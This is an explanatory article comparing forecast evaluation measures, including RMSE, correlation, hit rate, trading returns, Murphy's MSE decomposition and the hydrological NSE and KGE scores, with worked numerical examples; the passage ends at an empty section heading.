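# Judging forecasts by more than root-mean-square error: correlation, directional accuracy and trading returns

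## What do the common measures of a forecast compute?

A forecast states ahead of time what some quantity will be, such as tomorrow's high temperature, next quarter's inflation or the price of gas a week from now. Forecast evaluation, which meteorologists call verification, compares forecasts with what happened, to find out what a forecaster is getting wrong and to choose between rival forecasters or methods. This requires a rule for turning a long list of forecasts and outcomes into one number. *Potential root mean square error skill score* (Mayer and Yang, 2024) cites the statistician Tilmann Gneiting as saying that squared error is by far the most common of the many available rules. It is usually reported as the root-mean-square error (RMSE), which gives the typical size of an error. Users who care more about which way things will move, or how much money they can make from knowing it,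 can use correlation, hit rates and trading returns, which can rank the same forecasters in quite a different order.

### Errors, baselines and honest tests

The outcome is the actual value of the quantity being forecast, and the error is the forecast minus the outcome. The forecast origin is the last data point known to the forecaster, and the horizon is the length of time from the origin to the target (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022, *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*).

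Whether an error of four degrees is large depends on how hard the forecasting was, so evaluators compare the forecast with a baseline, a simple rule that anyone could follow. The simplest baseline is the no-change forecast, which predicts the last observed value. Weather forecasters call it persistence. Brooks and Doswell (1996), in *A Comparison of Measures-Oriented and Distributions-Oriented Approaches to Forecast Verification*, scored 590 forecasts of the daily high temperature in Oklahoma City. Persistence, which here means repeating yesterday's high, had an RMSE of 9.16°F, compared with 3.80°F for the local forecasters of the US National Weather Service.

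The no-change forecast is a hard baseline to beat on series that resemble a random walk, in which each new value is the last value plus fresh noise that averages zero. Hewamalage and colleagues point out that on a true random walk it is the best possible forecast in theory, and that any method that achieves a smaller error does so by luck. They count stock prices, wind speed and wind power among the series that come close to a random walk. On such series even good methods often improve on no change by only a few per cent, so a results table without that baseline is nearly impossible to interpret.

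A forecast's score also depends on which data are used. A method tuned on one stretch of history will look good on that stretch partly because it has fitted the noise as well as the pattern, which statisticians call overfitting. To guard against this, they use out-of-sample testing, which means setting some of the data aside, building the method on the rest, and scoring only its forecasts of the held-out data. *Simple forecasting models*, a set of online notes from Duke University, gives an example with 100 observations, the last 20 of them held out. Even a very simple model had a mean squared error of 0.89 on the data used to fit it and 1.02 on the held-out data. But someone who tries a great many models on the held-out data and keeps the best has, in effect, fitted that data too.

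### The formulas

One can score a forecast on levels (the index stands at 5,020) or on changes (the index rose by 20). For a forecast one step ahead, RMSE is the same either way, because the last known level is part of both the forecast and the outcome and cancels when one subtracts one from the other. Correlation, however, depends on the choice. *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM* (2026), a study of S&P 500 stock index forecasts, notes that the correlation between predicted and actual levels is often above 0.99 for any model that predicts something near the previous level. A forecast of no change would do about as well. This is a strong reason to score changes, so in the formulas below f is the forecast change, y the actual change and n the number of cases.

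**Root-mean-square error.** Square each error, average the squares, take the square root:

RMSE = √[ (1/n) Σ (fᵢ − yᵢ)² ]

Root-mean-square error (RMSE) is the square root of the mean squared error (MSE). It is in the same units as the thing being forecast. A perfect forecast scores zero, and large misses count heavily because the errors are squared. Brooks and Doswell compare one forecaster who is wrong by 1° ten times with another who is exactly right nine times and wrong by 10° once. Both have an average absolute error of 1°, but the first has an RMSE of 1° and the second 3.16°. *Forecast verification*, an online guide by the Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research (JWGFVR), shows the same effect in a set of ten temperature forecasts. The squared errors add up to 100, which gives an RMSE of 3.2°C, and a single miss of 6° contributes 36 of the 100.

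**Out-of-sample R².** This puts the MSE next to a baseline's, on data that played no part in building the forecast:

R² = 1 − MSE of the forecast / MSE of the baseline

A perfect forecast scores one, and a forecast only as accurate as the baseline scores zero. Scores have no lower limit, so a forecast much worse than the baseline can score −3 or −300. The measure goes by several names. JWGFVR calls it the reduction of variance, while NOAA Space Weather Prediction Center's *10.7 Solar Flux Forecast Skill Plot* uses "prediction efficiency" for the version whose baseline is the average outcome. Readers need to know what the baseline was and whether a quoted improvement refers to MSE or RMSE. For example, the Oklahoma forecasters' RMSE was 58% below that of persistence, which works out to an R² of 0.83.

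**Correlation.** Pearson's r measures how closely the pairs of forecast and outcome follow a straight line:

r = Σ (fᵢ − f̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[ Σ (fᵢ − f̄)² · Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)² ]

where f̄ and ȳ are the average forecast and the average outcome. It runs from −1 to 1. Since the formula subtracts the averages and divides by the spreads, adding 4 to every forecast leaves r where it was, and so does multiplying every forecast by ten. In JWGFVR's ten temperature forecasts r is 0.914, although the forecasts were on average 0.8° too warm.

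**Hit rate.** This is the share of cases in which the forecast has the right sign:

Hit rate = (number of cases where fᵢ and yᵢ have the same sign) / n

The hit rate doesn't depend on the size of the move. It is hard to interpret without the base rate, the share of cases in which the outcome goes up, so *When Directional Accuracy Lies* (2026), a benchmark of stock forecasts, subtracts the score of a forecaster who always says "up". The term also has two meanings. In economics and finance, the hit rate covers rises and falls together, but meteorologists often use it for the share of actual events that were forecast. In JWGFVR's invented year of rain forecasts, the forecasts predicted rain on 82 of the 105 rainy days, a hit rate of 78% in the meteorologists' sense, and were right on 304 of all 365 days, or 83%.

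**Sign-trading return.** Suppose someone buys one unit whenever the forecast is up and sells one unit whenever it is down. If the forecast is down and the price falls by 3, the seller earns 3. Over the whole run the trader earns

Total return = Σ sign(fᵢ) · yᵢ

where the sign is +1 for an upward forecast and −1 for a downward one. Size matters again here, but only the size of the outcome. A forecast of +0.1 leads to exactly the same trade as a forecast of +10. The formula leaves out trading costs.

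**Sharpe ratio.** Two traders can earn the same total, one of them steadily and the other through wild swings. The economist William Sharpe proposed a ratio in 1966 that separates them. As Gundersen explains in *The Sharpe Ratio* (2022), it starts from the excess return, meaning what the strategy earned beyond a nearly riskless investment such as a high-quality bond:

Sharpe ratio = average excess return / standard deviation of excess returns

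A Sharpe ratio in a forecasting paper need not involve trading or money. *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting* (2026), for example, treats the difference between two forecasts' losses in each period as a return, so the ratio measures how dependably one forecast beats the other. On US quarterly data, this often ranked the models differently from RMSE. The Survey of Professional Forecasters, a long-running poll of economists, proved hard to beat mostly because it rarely failed badly.

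Researchers disagree about which of these measures should come first. The S&P 500 study relies mainly on RMSE because correlation does not distinguish between its models. *Liquid Neural Network Models for Natural Gas Spot Price Time-Series Forecasting* (2026) reports RMSE, R², correlation and the hit rate, but chooses its models by correlation because one extreme observation during a price spike can dominate RMSE. The studies differ partly because the first correlated index levels, while the second was concerned with returns.

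### Consistency, quality and value

The six measures do not all capture the same kind of merit. The standard classification comes from the meteorologist Allan Murphy, who distinguished three kinds of goodness in *What is a good forecast?* (1993).

Consistency is the match between the forecast and what the forecaster believes. Someone who expects a rise of 2 but publishes a rise of 1 to avoid looking foolish is being inconsistent. Brooks and Doswell observe that consistency is the only kind of goodness entirely under the forecaster's control. Outsiders can hardly ever check it, because they can't see what the forecaster believes, and none of the six measures tests for it.

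A forecast's quality is how well it matches the outcome, and its value is the benefit people get from using it to make decisions. A forecast can have high quality and little value, or the reverse, and JWGFVR gives an example of each. A forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season is of high quality but almost no use. A weather model that predicts scattered thunderstorms in the right region but puts each one in the wrong place scores poorly on most standard measures, but it may be just what a forecaster needs to warn the public.

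Murphy reported that the relationship between a forecast's quality and its value is nonlinear, and that value may even fall as quality rises if one reduces quality to a single number. Twenty years later *Wind Energy* (2013), a review of wind power forecasting, still found it unclear how better scores would translate into gains for power system operators, particularly when they use their existing forecasts poorly.

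Quality itself has many sides. JWGFVR lists nine of what Murphy called its attributes (Brooks and Doswell count ten), and four of them matter most for the measures above:

- Bias is the gap between the average forecast and the average outcome.
- Association is the strength of the straight-line relationship between forecasts and outcomes.
- Accuracy is how small the errors are.
- Skill is accuracy relative to a baseline.

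Correlation measures only association, while RMSE measures accuracy. Bias increases RMSE, but RMSE alone doesn't show how much of the error comes from bias. Splitting the MSE algebraically does. An unbiased forecast can still be inaccurate. Brooks and Doswell point out that forecasting the annual average high temperature every day would be unbiased but very inaccurate, and that a forecast 10°F too warm every day might well be more accurate. Out-of-sample R² measures skill, which is accuracy relative to a baseline. The hit rate measures accuracy in predicting the direction of the outcome, and comparing it with a baseline's hit rate gives a measure of skill.

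The sign-trading return and the Sharpe ratio measure a forecast's value to one particular user, who trades one unit at a time on the sign of the forecast and has no costs. A power company or a farmer would need a different calculation. *Forecasting Electricity Prices* (2022), a review of that field, counts both extra revenue and steadier revenue as value. The two trading measures roughly match these, since the total return measures only revenue and the Sharpe ratio also reflects how steady it is.

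### Four forecasts of the same eight changes

An invented example shows how much the measures can disagree. A price changes eight times, and the changes add up to zero. Four sets of forecasts predict these changes.

| Period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | +2 | −1 | +1 | −2 | +3 | −3 | +1 | −1 |
| Cautious | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +1 | −1 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
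| Bold | +5 | −5 | +5 | −5 | +5 | −5 | +5 | −5 |
| Small-moves | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Shifted | +6 | +3 | +5 | +2 | +7 | +1 | +5 | +3 |

Cautious never predicts a move of more than one point, and Bold always predicts a move of five. Small-moves gets the sign right on every move of one or two points and wrong on both moves of three. Shifted is the true outcome plus 4, and is the only one of the four forecasts with any bias.

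Cautious's errors are −1.5, +1.5, −1.5, +1.5, −2, +2, −1.5 and +1.5. Their squares add up to 21.5 and average 2.69, so the root-mean-square error is √2.69, or 1.64. The forecasts and outcomes both average zero, so their correlation is the sum of their products, 6, divided by the square root of the product of their sums of squares, √(3.5 × 30), which gives 0.59. The signs agree in periods 1, 4, 5 and 6, which makes four hits out of eight. A trader who followed the forecast signs would earn 2 − 1 − 1 + 2 + 3 + 3 − 1 − 1 = 6.

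| Forecast | RMSE | Correlation | Hits out of 8 | Total sign-trading return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1.64 | 0.59 | 4 | 6 |
| Bold | 3.35 | 0.90 | 8 | 14 |
| Small-moves | 2.06 | 0.13 | 6 | 2 |
| Shifted | 4.00 | 1.00 | 4 | 0 |
| No change | 1.94 | undefined | no direction | no trades |

The no-change forecast is zero in every period. Its correlation with the outcomes is undefined, because the formula divides zero by zero, and it gives a trader no signal to buy or sell. It still has a lower RMSE than three of the four forecasts. With no change as the baseline, out-of-sample R² is 0.28 for Cautious, −0.13 for Small-moves, −2.00 for Bold and −3.27 for Shifted.

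With a safe rate of zero and a divisor of eight in the standard deviation, the Sharpe ratios are 2.11 for Bold, 0.42 for Cautious, 0.13 for Small-moves and zero for Shifted. In this example, their order must match that of the total returns because every trader wins or loses the same eight amounts and only the signs differ.

Cautious has the lowest RMSE but gets the direction right only half the time. Shifted has the highest correlation, but it also has the largest RMSE in the table and earns nothing. Bold has the most hits and the highest trading returns, with an RMSE about twice that of Cautious. Hits and returns can still produce different rankings. Small-moves has more hits than Cautious (six to four) but earns less (2 points to 6).

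## How are RMSE and correlation related, and what does each miss?

Shifted had a perfect correlation with the outcomes but the largest RMSE in the table, while Cautious had the lowest RMSE but a correlation of only 0.59. Both results follow from the way the mean squared error (MSE) splits into three parts. One part is the error that a forecast's correlation leaves unexplained. The other two come from faults that a forecast can have even when its correlation is perfect.

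### Splitting the mean squared error

Write s_f for the standard deviation of the forecasts and s_y for that of the outcomes, both with a divisor of n. For any list of numbers, the average of the squares equals the square of the average plus the variance. The errors f − y are such a list, and their average is f̄ − ȳ, so

MSE = (f̄ − ȳ)² + variance of (f − y)

The variance of a difference depends on the two separate variances and on the correlation:

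variance of (f − y) = s_f² − 2r·s_f·s_y + s_y²

Now add and subtract r²·s_y². The terms s_f² − 2r·s_f·s_y + r²·s_y² make a perfect square, and s_y² − r²·s_y² is left over:

MSE = (f̄ − ȳ)² + (s_f − r·s_y)² + (1 − r²)·s_y²

Khatami, Peterson and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Catchment Models as Multiple Working Hypotheses*, credit Allan Murphy with showing in 1988 that a skill score based on squared error is determined by the means, the standard deviations and the correlation.

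The term (f̄ − ȳ)² is the overall bias. It is zero when the forecasts are right on average.

The term (s_f − r·s_y)² penalizes forecasts that vary too much or too little. It is zero when the forecasts have a standard deviation of r·s_y, which is smaller than that of the outcomes unless the correlation is perfect. A forecaster with a correlation of 0.5 can anticipate only part of each movement, and gets the lowest squared error by making forecasts that vary half as much as the outcomes. Meteorologists call the wrong amount of variation conditional bias, because the typical error then depends on the forecast. If the forecasts vary too much, the high ones tend to be too high and the low ones too low.

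What remains, (1 − r²)·s_y², is the missing association. No change to the level or scale of the forecasts can reduce it.

For the four forecasts of the same eight changes, the parts are:

| Forecast | Overall bias | Wrong scale | Missing association | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0 | 0.22 | 2.46 | 2.69 |
| Bold | 0 | 10.56 | 0.69 | 11.25 |
| Small-moves | 0 | 0.56 | 3.69 | 4.25 |
| Shifted | 16 | 0 | 0 | 16 |

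About 94% of Bold's MSE comes from forecasts that vary too much. Their standard deviation is 5, when the ideal for a correlation of 0.90 would have been 1.75. Cautious has the lowest RMSE, but its forecasts vary slightly too little, with a standard deviation of 0.66 against an ideal of 1.13. Most of Small-moves' error comes from imperfect correlation with the outcomes, and all of Shifted's error is bias.

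### Recalibration

Bias and wrong scale are the two faults that a straight-line adjustment can repair. Recalibration replaces each forecast f with

ȳ + b·(f − f̄), where b = r·s_y / s_f

Regressing the outcomes on the forecasts gives this line. Adjusting the forecasts with it reduces the first two parts of the MSE to zero and leaves an RMSE of s_y·√(1 − r²). The adjustment subtracts 4 from each of Shifted's forecasts, multiplies Bold's by 0.35, so that ±5 becomes ±1.75, and multiplies Cautious's by 1.71.

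After this ideal recalibration the RMSEs are 0 for Shifted, 0.83 for Bold, 1.57 for Cautious and 1.92 for Small-moves. Cautious had been first of the four and is now third, while Shifted has gone from last to first. The new order is the order of the correlations, and it has to be, since r is the only thing in the remaining term that differs between forecasts of the same outcomes. (A strongly negative correlation would do as well as a positive one, because the fitted line would turn the forecasts upside down.)

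These corrections use hindsight, because they rely on the averages, standard deviations and correlation of the same eight outcomes that the forecasts are supposed to predict. Recalibration fitted this way can never raise the MSE, and it nearly always lowers it a little, even for a worthless forecast. Small-moves's recalibrated RMSE of 1.92 is therefore no sign of skill, although it is just below the no-change forecast's 1.94. Its r² is 0.017, whereas repeatedly shuffling its eight forecasts at random would give an average r² of 1/7, or about 0.14.

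In practice a forecaster must fit the line on earlier data and apply it to later data. Suppose one fits it on periods 1 to 4 and scores the result on periods 5 to 8:

| Forecast | Slope b from periods 1–4 | RMSE in periods 5–8, as issued | RMSE in periods 5–8, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1.0 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| Bold | 0.3 | 3.16 | 1.12 |
| Small-moves | 1.5 | 2.83 | 3.20 |
| Shifted | 1.0 | 4.00 | 0 |

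Bold and Shifted still gain a great deal, because their faults were large and the same in both halves. Cautious doesn't change, and Small-moves gets worse. In all four early periods, Small-moves had the right direction but its forecasts were slightly too small, so the fitted line stretched them. It was then wrong about the two largest moves. Four cases are far too few to fit anything on, but the same thing can happen with longer records when the relationship between forecasts and outcomes is weak or changes over time.

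Weather services separate these stages. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), a United Nations agency, has rules for forecasts from 30 days to two years ahead. The 2007 version, *Standardized Verification System (SVS) for Long-Range Forecasts (LRF)*, distinguishes raw forecasts, "calibrated" ones with a simple correction of mean and variance, and "recalibrated" ones with a more complex correction based on the model's skill in forecasting past seasons. At the time, most centres issued calibrated forecasts. WMO preferred to leave recalibrated forecasts out of the scores it published for comparison, but encouraged centres to show them on their own websites.

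The same rules include the "Murphy decomposition", which splits the squared error into three parts, among the core scores. Centres should report the correlation, the ratio of forecast variance to observed variance, and the overall bias, with an estimate of statistical significance for each. Significance matters more for seasonal forecasts than for daily ones because a centre has far fewer past seasons than past days to test on.

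Meteorologists usually write the decomposition as a skill score. Dividing the MSE by s_y² and subtracting the result from one gives R² with the average outcome as the baseline:

R² = r² − (r − s_f/s_y)² − ((f̄ − ȳ)/s_y)²

climpred, a software package for checking climate predictions, still offers this as "Murphy's Mean Square Error Skill Score". The formula makes it plain that r² is a ceiling. A forecast reaches it only if its bias and its scale are both exactly right. For Bold the ceiling is 0.82 and the actual score is −2.00.

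### Levels, changes and departures from normal

Correlation is not affected by a forecast's bias or scale, which is easy to allow for once one knows about it. Trends cause a less obvious problem, because they can produce a very high correlation for a forecast that contains no useful information.

*A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM* shows that a forecast can have a nearly perfect correlation with the S&P 500 and still be slightly less accurate than the no-change forecast. On about 966 trading days from September 2021 to July 2025, the no-change forecast had a correlation of 0.9973 with the actual index. A least-squares regression on nine market and economic variables had a correlation of 0.9971, as did each of its four variants. All five regressions had a higher RMSE than the no-change forecast, at 54.6 to 55.2 index points against 53.2.

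The decomposition explains the high correlation. If forecasts and outcomes have the same average and standard deviation, it simplifies to MSE = 2(1 − r)·s_y². Putting in the no-change forecast's numbers gives a standard deviation of about 720 points for the index over those four years. A typical daily miss of 53 points is small by comparison, so r must be close to one.

A forecaster who predicted the opposite of every daily move would forecast a fall of 40 points when the index was about to rise by 40. Each error would be twice the day's change, so the RMSE would be about 106 points. By the same formula, the correlation between predicted and actual levels would still be about 0.99, but the correlation between predicted and actual changes would be −1.

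For a series that drifts or trends, it is better to correlate changes than levels. The correlations are then much smaller, but a correlation of 0.1 on daily changes is more informative than one of 0.99 on levels, even if it may disappoint a reader used to the higher number.

Seasons can inflate the correlation for temperature forecasts, just as trends can for share prices. Where summers are hot and winters are cold, a forecast based only on the calendar will correlate strongly with the actual temperature over a year. Weather services therefore work with anomalies, which are departures from the long-term average for that place and time of year. If c is that average, the anomaly correlation is the correlation between f − c and y − c, so a forecaster gets no credit for knowing that July is warmer than January. WMO's long-range rules also use anomalies for the persistence baseline. They add the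 latest anomaly to the normal value for the coming season, because spring's temperature would be a poor forecast of summer's.

Anomaly correlation still misses the errors that other correlations miss. In *Skill scores and correlation coefficients in model verification*, Murphy and Epstein (1989) applied the decomposition to a small sample of a weather model's forecasts of geopotential height, roughly the altitude at which air pressure falls to a given value, 1 to 10 days ahead. They argued that the squared anomaly correlation measures potential skill, the skill a forecast would have without its biases. After about four days, the model's actual skill was considerably lower than its potential skill. The main reason was conditional bias, because the forecasts still included weather features that were not predictable that far ahead. Smoothing the forecasts would reduce this bias.

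I think a correlation is most useful when read as a measure of potential rather than actual skill. Users can rely on it if they have a long record of the forecaster's past work and reason to think the forecaster's habits are stable, because they can then correct the level and scale of the forecasts and achieve most of that potential skill. Users who have to act on the published number can't make those corrections, so they shouldn't rely on the correlation alone.

 

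Murphy (1995), in *The coefficients of correlation and determination as measures of performance*, concluded that correlation and its square are not enough on their own to support firm judgments about how good a forecaster is or which of two forecasters is better.

Spearman's rank correlation replaces each forecast and each outcome with its rank, then correlates the ranks. It suits cases where only the order matters, such as picking which of fifty shares will do best, and a single extreme value affects it less than it affects ordinary correlation. But it discards more information about size. Someone who predicted the cube of each of the eight outcomes (+8 for +2, −27 for −3) would have a perfect rank correlation, an ordinary correlation of 0.91 and an RMSE of 12.4.

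### Two scores from hydrology

Hydrologists, who model how much water a river will carry, have argued about these issues for decades because their models tend to get floods wrong in a particular way. Their traditional score is the Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE), which dates from 1970:

NSE = 1 − MSE / s_y²

This is R² with the average flow as the baseline, so a model that scores zero is no better than forecasting that average every time. The average is taken over the test period, so nobody could have known it beforehand, but it is still an easy baseline to beat for a river with strong seasons.

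Since the NSE depends on squared error, it is highest when the predictions vary less than the river does. Jawad, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Model Performance by Adapting the KGE Metric*, explain the practical result. Models tuned on squared error tend to underestimate flood peaks and to overestimate the flow as the water recedes, and these are periods when accuracy is especially important. In 2009 Hoshin Gupta, Harald Kling and colleagues took the decomposition apart and put the pieces back together differently. The Kling-Gupta efficiency (KGE) is

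KGE = 1 − √[ (1 − f̄/ȳ)² + (1 − s_f/s_y)² + (1 − r)² ]

It equals one when the predictions have the right average, the right standard deviation and a correlation of one. The important difference from squared error is that the ideal standard deviation for the predictions is the river's own, s_y, whatever the correlation, instead of r·s_y.

A model that always predicts the average flow has an NSE of zero but a KGE of 1 − √2, or −0.41, if its correlation is counted as zero. The correlation is actually undefined, because the predictions don't vary. Some hydrologists therefore use a rescaled version, 1 − (1 − KGE)/√2, which gives the average-flow model a score of zero. In a study of Australian rivers, Khatami and colleagues preferred this version to the NSE because they considered it more reliable. They also used a 2012 variant of the KGE that divides each standard deviation by the corresponding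 mean before comparing them, so that an error in the average has less effect on the variability term.

The KGE works less well outside hydrology because it divides by the average outcome. It is undefined for the eight price changes, which average zero. It also depends on where a scale has its zero. If temperatures average 1°C and the forecasts average 2°C, the bias term is 1. In Fahrenheit, the same averages are 33.8° and 35.6°, and the term is 0.003. River flow avoids both problems, at least in rivers that seldom run dry, because it has a natural zero and an average well above it.

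### Why no regression can maximise both

Gupta, Kling and colleagues showed in 2009 that when a river model is tuned to minimise squared error, its predicted flow tends to vary less than the observed flow. Tyralis and Papacharalampous proved in *Kling-Gupta linear regression* (June 2026) that no linear regression can maximise both the Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE) and the Kling-Gupta efficiency (KGE), except in the trivial case of a perfect fit.

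They compared two ways of fitting the same linear model: ordinary least squares, which minimises the MSE and so maximises the NSE, and what they call Kling-Gupta regression, which maximises the KGE. Both give predictions with the correct mean on the training data. The least-squares predictions have a standard deviation of r·s_y, the value that minimises the MSE in the decomposition. Kling-Gupta regression multiplies each least-squares coefficient by s_y divided by the standard deviation of the least-squares predictions, or 1/r, which raises the standard deviation of the predictions to s_y. The correlation on the training data stays the same because this only stretches the predictions.

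On the training data, both scores then depend only on r. Least squares has an NSE of r² and a KGE of √2·r + 1 − √2, while Kling-Gupta regression has an NSE of 2r − 1 and a KGE of r. Whenever r is below one, least squares has the higher NSE and Kling-Gupta regression has the higher KGE.

Tyralis and Papacharalampous checked this with a simulation of a million training cases and a million test cases, in which the predictor had a correlation of only 0.29 with the outcome. On the test data the outcomes had a variance of 4.37. The least-squares predictions had a variance of 0.36 and the Kling-Gupta predictions 4.35, and both had a correlation of 0.287. Their formulas imply the following scores for this set-up, with the average outcome added for comparison:

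| Prediction | RMSE | NSE | KGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average outcome | 2.09 | 0 | −0.41 |
| Least squares | 2.00 | 0.08 | −0.01 |
| Kling-Gupta regression | 2.49 | −0.43 | 0.29 |

The KGE puts Kling-Gupta regression well ahead of least squares, although its squared error is worse than that of predicting the average every time, as it is whenever r is below 0.5. When r is exactly zero, least squares predicts the average, but Kling-Gupta regression still produces predictions that vary as much as the outcomes. With a single predictor, positive and negative slopes then score equally well.

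The practical application used daily flow records from ten French catchments, the areas of land that drain into a river. Tyralis and Papacharalampous fitted least-squares and Kling-Gupta regressions on data from 1999–2008 and tested them on data from 2009–2018, predicting each day's flow from that of the previous day or the previous two days. On the training data, least squares had the higher NSE and Kling-Gupta regression the higher KGE in every catchment. The test results were similar, with slight changes in the ranking. The differences were small where both scores were close to one.

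This is an easy test because a river's flow today is usually close to its flow yesterday. As with the S&P 500, yesterday's value alone has a high correlation with today's. In the model with one predictor, the Kling-Gupta slope is the standard deviation of today's flow divided by that of yesterday's. These are the same series one day apart, so the slope is almost exactly one and the method nearly reproduces the no-change forecast. Least squares instead predicts a value between yesterday's flow and the average. Meteorologists call this damped persistence, and WMO recommends it as an optional second baseline.

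The proof covers only linear models. Tyralis and Papacharalampous point out that real hydrological models are nonlinear and that extending the result to them is an open problem, although nonlinear models tuned on the KGE often show the same wider swings. Nobody has identified what quantity a KGE-tuned model estimates. Least squares, by contrast, estimates the mean outcome given what the forecaster knows, which makes squared error a consistent scoring function for the mean.

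They leave the choice of score to whoever will use the forecast, which is harder to dispute than Khatami and colleagues' general preference for the KGE. An engineer who feeds simulated flows into a study of flood defences needs floods of a realistic size, even if some arrive on the wrong day. A dam operator who wants the best single estimate of tomorrow's inflow is better off with a least-squares fit, whose forecasts vary less. The modeller needs to know which score will be used before fitting the model.

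### A Kling-Gupta score for changing conditions

Both efficiencies compare a whole record with one long-term average, which is a weak standard for a river that floods every spring and nearly dries up every autumn. In April 2026, Jawad and colleagues proposed a version of the KGE that replaces this average with one that changes over time. They divide the observed and simulated flow records into sections and compute the average of each section. The bias term compares the observed and simulated averages section by section, and the other two terms compare the departures from those averages. This resembles anomaly correlation, except that the averages come from each particular month or season on record instead of a long-term normal.

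They tested it on 20 years of daily flow in 15 US catchments, from snowy to arid. For each catchment, they trained hydrological models of differing complexity and small neural networks, once on the rescaled KGE and once on the new score. The gains came mainly at low and intermediate flows, which models trained on the rescaled KGE often got badly wrong. Accuracy at high flows changed little, and in a few catchments it got slightly worse. Sections of about 30 days worked best, and with much shorter sections the models began to underestimate floods.

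The ordinary score hardly reflected the improvement, staying around 0.8 or higher in all 15 catchments whichever score the modellers had trained on. Models trained on the new score reached about 0.60 to 0.87 on it, while those trained on the ordinary score ranged from −0.40 to 0.75. A model usually does better on the score it was trained on, so the stronger evidence is that training on the new score brought the simulated low flows closer to the observed ones when plotted.

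The study's gains are somewhat less certain than they look. Jawad and colleagues trained each model from ten random starting points and kept the run with the best average result on the training and evaluation years together, so the evaluation years were not fully held out. They also chose the 30-day length by judgement after comparing results on the same 15 catchments.

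## Which forecasts does RMSE favour, and when is it the right measure?

RMSE is the right measure when the forecast is supposed to be the mean of the possible outcomes, given what the forecaster knows. Many plans need the mean because means add up. A chain of shops can sum the mean sales forecasts for its branches to get the mean forecast for the whole chain, which doesn't generally work with medians or most likely values.

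### Squared error and the mean

Behind a forecast of a single number there is usually a range of possible outcomes, some more likely than others. The forecaster has to boil that range down, and the mean and the median are two ways to do it. Gneiting (2010), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, argues that the score has to match the choice. Write S(x, y) for the penalty when the forecast is x and the outcome turns out to be y. The score is a consistent scoring function for the mean if, whatever the probabilities of the outcome Y,

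E[S(mean, Y)] ≤ E[S(x, Y)] for every x

where E stands for the expected value. In other words, no other forecast has a lower expected penalty than the mean. The definition for the median is the same with the median in its place. This is not the same as Murphy's "consistency", which means reporting what one believes, but the two are connected. If someone asks for the mean and scores it with a function that is consistent for the mean, the forecaster has no reason to report anything else.

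The mean minimises expected squared error because the expected squared error of a forecast x is the variance of the outcome plus (x − mean)², and only the second part depends on x. The median minimises expected absolute error. Raising a forecast slightly increases the absolute error if the outcome is below the forecast and reduces it if the outcome is above, and these effects balance when half the probability lies on each side.

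Suppose an outcome is 0 with probability 0.8 and 10 with probability 0.2. The mean is 2 and the median is 0. A forecast of 2 has a squared error of 4 when the outcome is 0 and 64 when it is 10, for an average of 16.

| Forecast | RMSE | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (the mean) | 4.00 | 3.2 |
| 0 (the median) | 4.47 | 2.0 |

Neither forecaster knows more than the other, and each does better on one of the scores. Over 100 such cases, though, the forecasts of 2 add up to the expected total of 200, while the forecasts of 0 add up to 0.

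A mismatched score can also favour a forecaster who knows nothing. Gneiting simulated 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset whose long-run average was 1. A "statistician" knew the process and forecast the true mean for each day, an "optimist" always forecast 5, and a "pessimist" always forecast 0.05. The statistician had the lowest mean squared error, at 5.07 against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. But the pessimist had a slightly lower mean absolute error than the statistician, 0.96 against 0.97. This doesn't make absolute error a bad score, because a statistician who knew it would be used could have forecast the median, about 0.455 times the mean, and scored 0.86.

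Mayer and Yang compared 32,400 ways of turning weather forecasts into day-ahead forecasts of solar power, each scored over a full year, and none was best on both RMSE and mean absolute error. The method with the lowest RMSE reduced it by 36.1% relative to a simple baseline, while the method with the lowest mean absolute error reduced RMSE by 33.7%. A linear recalibration to minimise squared error would have changed these reductions to 36.4% and 36.1%. Most of the gap therefore came from how the forecasts were scaled, and very little from how much information they contained about the next day's sunshine.

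Squared error is one of many scores that are consistent for the mean. The statistician Leonard Savage showed in 1971 that, under mild conditions, they all have the form

S(x, y) = φ(y) − φ(x) − φ′(x)·(y − x)

where φ is a convex function, one that curves upwards, and φ′ is its slope. Choosing φ(x) = x² gives (x − y)². Apart from multiples of itself, squared error is the only member of this family, known as the Bregman functions, that depends solely on the size of the miss. It is also the only symmetric one. Someone who wants the mean, and who minds a miss of 3 equally in either direction and at any level, is left with squared error.

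### When scores for the mean disagree

Two scores can rank the same two forecasters differently even when both are consistent for the mean, meaning that the mean is the best forecast under each. *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts* (Patton, 2020) showed that the rankings are guaranteed to agree only if the forecasters' models have the right form, their estimated parameters are free of error, and one forecaster knows everything the other knows.

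One of Patton's examples has two forecasters who each use their information perfectly but know different things. The outcome goes up or down by 1 with equal probability, falls by a further 5 in the 5% of periods when there is a crisis, and includes random noise with a variance of 1. The "local" forecaster knows about the first movement and the "crisis" forecaster knows about the second. The mean squared error is 2.19 for the local forecaster and 2.00 for the crisis forecaster. With φ(x) = 2eˣ, which gives more weight to errors at high values and less to errors at low ones, the expected penalties are 2.43 and 2.93, so the local forecaster now ranks first.

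Patton also compared one-year forecasts of US inflation from 1982 to 2016. On squared error, the Federal Reserve staff did best, followed by the Survey of Professional Forecasters and then a University of Michigan survey of consumers. The order changed under other scores suited to judging forecasts of the mean. None of the differences was statistically significant, so the inflation data illustrate the problem but don't show how often it matters. Gneiting had recommended that anyone requesting a forecast name either the score or the quantity wanted. Patton's result means naming the quantity is often not enough, and forecasters should know the exact score in advance.

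### A few large errors can decide the result

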